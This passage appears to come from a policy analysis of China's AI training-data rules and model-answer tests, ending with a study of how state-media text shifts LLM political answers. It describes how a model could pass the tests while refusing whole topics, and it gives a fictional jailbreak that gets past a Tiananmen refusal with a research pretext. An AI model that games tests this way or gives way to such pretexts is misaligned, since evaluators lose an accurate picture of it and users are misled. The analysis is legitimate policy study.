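A developer can also put questions to a foreign model and use its answers as training data. This is common in fine-tuning because good examples written by people are expensive. Fu and colleagues cite Alpaca, a small model that Stanford University researchers fine-tuned on instructions and answers generated through OpenAI's paid interface. A Chinese developer that did the same would train its model to answer as OpenAI's does, including on questions about values.

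In its section on fine-tuning, the 2024 draft of the companion standard required developers using AI-generated data to record which model or service had generated it, which version they had used and when they had obtained the data. They had to attach the version and date to each item. They also had to pay particular attention to the listed safety risks and filter out any data that contained them.

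In the final version, the State Administration for Market Regulation kept the record-keeping rule and expanded the records to include the company that provided the AI service, so an assessor could see that a dataset came from OpenAI. It dropped the specific filtering rule for AI-generated data, but the general rule still requires developers to remove known risks from all fine-tuning data. It also added a duty to check AI-generated data for false information that might mislead the model. The recommended check for conflicts with "human values" covers data from knowledge distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. This check comes closest to addressing the values a model may pick up from a foreign one, but it is optional in the assessment.

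Industry white papers have tended to express little concern about this data. Fu and colleagues argued that AI-generated data is usually safe because the strong models that produce it have good safeguards, though they still advised developers to check samples by hand. Their argument is weaker for foreign models. An American company's safeguards may stop a model from explaining how to build a weapon, but they aren't designed to stop it from criticising the Communist Party. Such criticism could fall under the risks in Appendix A, in which case the general filter would have to catch it. An answer that merely assumes people should put their own wishes before their family's would pass the filter.

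It is also unclear whether a foreign model's answers count as data from a foreign source. If a developer in Hangzhou buys them from OpenAI, the supplier is abroad, and the developer would probably have to combine them with domestic data. If the developer runs a foreign model such as Llama on its own computers in mainland China, it generates the text itself, and the 2025 standard classifies data that a provider produces as self-collected. The developer could reasonably call that text domestic, and might even use it as the domestic share that the clause requires.

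The special record-keeping rules apply only to fine-tuning data. A developer that collects a web page for the main round of training has to record the page's address but doesn't have to find out whether a model wrote the text. The training data may therefore include a chatbot's answers that someone else published online.

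## Testing the model's answers and supplying Chinese data

A developer can change how a model answers, whatever the model has learned from foreign text. The State Administration for Market Regulation's 2025 standard sets tests for those answers, and several government bodies are separately trying to increase the supply of Chinese training data. Neither approach limits how much foreign text a developer can use.

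### Testing answers and refusals

A provider compiles three banks of questions, puts a random sample from each to its model and scores the results.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
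| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses at most 5% |

The 90% requirement is in the standard's main text, while the refusal percentages are part of the reference method in Appendix B. The main text requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to draw out illegal and unhealthy information, and to answer all others.

Without the third bank, a provider could score highly on the general test by training its model to refuse every question about China, because a refusal contains none of the listed risks. The third bank has to cover China's system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, along with gender, age, occupation and health. The model has to answer questions such as how China chooses its leaders, and the general test penalises answers that harm the national image or undermine national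 unity. A developer whose model learned about Chinese politics mainly from foreign newspapers therefore has to supply it with different answers.

A model may still be able to avoid a whole topic and pass. Each of the 13 topics needs only 20 questions, or 4% of a 500-question bank. With that minimum, a model that refused every question about China's system and answered everything else would refuse about 12 of the 300 sampled questions. The limit is 15, so it would usually pass. If it also refused every question about history, it would refuse about 24 and almost certainly fail. The provider of a specialised service, such as a medical chatbot, can leave irrelevant topics out of this bank but must then add them to the questions the chatbot should refuse.

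The general test has a similar weakness. The eight risks under core socialist values need 50 questions each, so they may make up only 400 of the 2,000. A model could give prohibited answers to half of those 400, answer all the others acceptably and still score exactly 90%.

Two other details make the tests harder to pass. The question banks must cover every language the service supports, so a provider can't test a bilingual chatbot only in Chinese, although there is no minimum number of questions per language. The standard defines model-generated content as the model's original output, before processing. A filter that deletes bad answers before users see them therefore doesn't help the model reach the required 90% score, so the developer has to change the model itself.

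### Training a model to give acceptable answers

Developers mostly do this through fine-tuning, which Fu and colleagues describe as having two stages. First, people write questions with correct answers for the model to learn from. Then they score or rank the model's own answers, and further training makes the model favour the kind they preferred.

The 2025 standard separates "functional" annotation, which teaches a model to do tasks, from "safety" annotation, which makes its answers safer. A reviewer must approve every item of safety data, but spot checks are enough for functional data. No one may review an item they wrote. Bit Wise reported that a draft of a separate annotation standard would have required safety items to make up at least 30% of all annotations.

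If a model answers a question about Chinese elections in the style of an American editorial, an annotator could write a replacement answer that describes the system of people's congresses. Training on enough such examples would change the model's usual answer. The standard requires only that the replacement avoid the listed risks, but a cautious annotator would probably stay close to official wording because it is the least likely to cause trouble.

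The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. It does not bar providers from reusing those questions in the formal assessment, and a model trained on them may do worse when a user words a question differently. The required monthly updates to the banks reduce this problem only if the new questions differ enough from the old ones.

Providers must also use technical measures to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", which might affect a model's general outlook. The phrase appears under accuracy, next to a duty to reduce errors, so it may mean little more than that a chatbot shouldn't present a fringe medical theory as fact. But the standard doesn't define it, and an official could take it to include mainstream Chinese opinion on, say, what adult children owe their parents. On that reading,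 the requirement would cover individualist assumptions that pass through the data screen. Assessors only check that the provider has such measures in place and don't score how mainstream the answers are.

### How officials check the results

As with the data tests, providers nearly always do the assessment themselves. According to Bit Wise, they also send the authorities their test questions, annotation rules and list of blocked keywords. The officials' own tests may differ from those in the standard, so a company that writes itself easy questions risks failing the official tests later.

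NetEase, which says provincial regulators often want higher scores, recommends a general bank of 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000. It also recommends a refusal rate of at least 97%, which would allow nine wrong answers in a sample of 300 instead of 15. NetEase sells help with these tests, so it gains from making them sound demanding. But a NetEase company helped draft the 2025 standard, so the firm probably has a good idea of what officials accept.

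The required tests use single questions and answers, with no attempt to trick the model. Bit Wise gave a fictional example of a model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square until the user claims to be studying foreign misinformation about it. Such a model could pass the tests. However, Bit Wise added that commercial Chinese models don't fall for tricks this simple and that services usually end a chat after a refusal.

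Some services still avoid the most sensitive subjects. Pierson and Wang write that DeepSeek's chatbot evaded questions about Xi Jinping and China's "zero COVID" policies. This may comply with the standard, because a provider can refuse up to 5% of ordinary questions or argue that these belong in the bank of questions to refuse. But the evasions suggest that the duty to answer is weaker in practice than it is in the written standard.

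### The case for controlling answers instead of data

Alibaba's researchers think the rules put too much weight on training data. Fu and colleagues argued that a data shortage was holding back China's foundation models, and that developers faced onerous duties to obtain consent for personal information and remove copyrighted text before training. They wanted regulators to relax these advance restrictions, control what models produce and provide remedies when something goes wrong. They also argued for keeping and labelling some bad material, saying this teaches a model to recognise risks better than deleting it would.

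An Alibaba article that Bit Wise quotes made exceptions for national security, personal information and trade secrets. Alibaba's proposal might leave much of the political screening in place, because separatism and incitement to subvert the state fall under national security.

Lin made a similar case for a policy of "loose in, strict out", in which regulators would ease controls on data and algorithms and focus on how people use the finished models. Lin cited research finding that European companies reduced their use of data by almost a quarter relative to North American ones after the EU's main privacy law took effect. That finding supports looser rules on personal information but is not evidence about political screening, which Lin did not discuss. Lin also conceded that regulating the early stages can make supervision cheaper.

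The white paper itself contains a good argument against relying on output tests. If a model takes on the outlook of its training text, a test for 31 listed risks will miss most of that outlook. Output tests also cover only a few thousand questions, while a popular chatbot receives millions. A determined user may also get the model to produce material that fine-tuning has only trained it to withhold.

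Stricter filtering of foreign text is not a better solution, because the data filter looks for the same 31 risks. Output control seems reasonable for specific prohibited statements, which people can recognise. Adding other text is more promising for addressing a model's broader assumptions, and Fu and colleagues recommended it.

### State-backed Chinese datasets

The most direct attempt to supply text that reflects Chinese values is WanJuan ("ten thousand scrolls"), a collection from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. Pierson and Wang report that it covers subjects such as history, law, medicine and current events, and is designed to align with "mainstream Chinese values". Developers anywhere can download it, and it also comes in Arabic, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese, so the laboratory evidently intends it for foreign developers too.

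In 2025, the education ministry, the National Language Commission and the CAC issued a guideline on digitising the Chinese language. Zhao (2025), in *Guideline to develop AI-backed Chinese language database*, reported that it calls for a national corpus by 2027 and a much larger presence for Chinese in generative AI worldwide by 2035. Many of the projects concern cultural heritage, including oracle bone inscriptions and a model for interpreting Classical Chinese. This fits the white paper's call for more classical literature. Fu and colleagues put the digitised share of China's ancient books below 30%, so there is plenty left to digitise. However, ancient texts could only be a small part of a modern model's training data, and they contain little that is relevant to today's politics.

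The National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026) has a different purpose. The government published a draft in April and the final version on 8 June. The draft calls for datasets in fields such as manufacturing, farming, healthcare and robotics by the end of 2028. Industrial data such as temperature readings from a steelworks won't make a model's outlook more or less Chinese. The draft's paragraph on ethics calls for datasets that benefit society and avoid bias and discrimination, but it doesn't mention core socialist values. The draft also supports part of Alibaba's and Lin's case by proposing wider fair use of copyrighted works and flexible regulation of the training stage.

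The state has also restricted the supply of public text. Fu and colleagues noted that the courts put more than 23 million judgments online in 2020 but only about 3 million in 2023, up to December. They added that most of the Chinese text used for Alibaba's Qwen models came from public websites such as Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, and very little came from the government.

Some accounts claim that Chinese text now makes up 60–80% of the training data for domestic models. Neither Zhao nor Pierson and Wang give such a figure, and anyone using it to judge the policy would first need to define it. Readers couldn't tell from a high share alone whether the text was official news, novels or shopping reviews.

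### The rules on human-like AI services

All these datasets are optional, but in December 2025 the CAC proposed a compulsory rule for chatbots that imitate people and offer emotional companionship. Article 10 of the draft, translated in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, required providers to use datasets that were consistent with core socialist values and reflected "excellent traditional Chinese culture". Taken literally, the second condition would have excluded almost all foreign text and much modern Chinese writing. Geopolitechs expected companies to struggle to turn the requirement into concrete steps. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) saw the draft as an attempt to build values into the data so that providers would not rely only on filtering answers.

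The CAC and four other bodies issued the final rules on 10 April 2026. They took effect on 15 July, as Science and Technology Daily reported in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). In the Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, Article 11 requires training data to come from lawful sources and to comply with the law and the requirements of core socialist values, but it no longer includes the condition about traditional culture.

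Unlike the Interim Measures, this binding rule applies core socialist values directly to training data, both for the main round of training and for fine-tuning. But it covers only services that simulate a human personality and have continuing emotional interaction with the public. Customer service, question-answering, office and educational tools are exempt if they don't involve such interaction.

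The rules don't explain how to show that a dataset meets the requirement. A provider could run the usual screen for the eight risks under core socialist values and argue that whatever passes complies. An official might want evidence that the data actively promotes the values, but that demand is harder to justify now that the traditional-culture condition has been removed. Article 11 does not mention foreign data, but it asks providers to increase the diversity of their training data, which is compatible with using some foreign data.

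### Evidence that training data changes political answers

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether adding Chinese text changes a model's values. The paper, which is the *Nature* article that Pierson and Wang describe, reports six studies, five of them on China.

The researchers gathered about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched CulturaX, an open training dataset with 189 million Chinese documents, for similar wording. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. Among documents mentioning particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, because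 other sites had copied the text.

A Chinese developer could classify CulturaX as a foreign source because it derives from Common Crawl, but it contains a large amount of Chinese state writing. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the study's companion site, puts the share from government websites alone at about 41 times Chinese Wikipedia's share. Place of origin is therefore a poor way to sort data by political outlook.

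The third study tested whether the Chinese text used in training changes a model's answers about China. The researchers took Llama 2, whose training data included little Chinese, and trained it further on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same subjects, or general web pages. They asked each version 144 questions about China and compared its answers with the original model's. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects in the same direction.

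When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. A version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country, while a version trained on the same number of general web pages still answered that it is an autocracy. This suggests that the choice of Chinese text matters more than the amount, so a developer that adds ordinary web pages to meet the requirement for domestic data may barely change its model's political answers.

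The experiment is a limited guide to the Chinese rules. It used a fairly small model, and the researchers couldn't tell how closely their method resembled commercial training. They measured favourable attitudes to a government, while the Chinese debate covers a much wider range of values. They also added Chinese text to a mostly English model, so they didn't test the fear in China, which is about the effect of English text on Chinese models.

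The other studies tested commercial models. Given the first half of distinctive phrases from state media, the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them, so they had probably seen the phrases in training. In another test, nine assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese version more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, against about 50% for questions on other subjects. The pattern also appeared with questions from real users. Across 37 countries, models tended to favour governments more in the local language where the press was less free, though this result is only a correlation.

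These results concern American models, which never had to pass China's tests, but they show why a Chinese provider should test every language it offers.

Solomon Messing, a co-author, later repeated the main tests on newer models and included a Chinese one. As judged by another AI model, DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of nine models in both Chinese and English. In spot checks, Messing found official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy" in its English answers. The audit can't show whether the model's favourable answers come from the Chinese text in its training data, the fine-tuning that Chinese rules encourage, or both. DeepSeek could find out by asking the model the same questions before and after fine-tuning.
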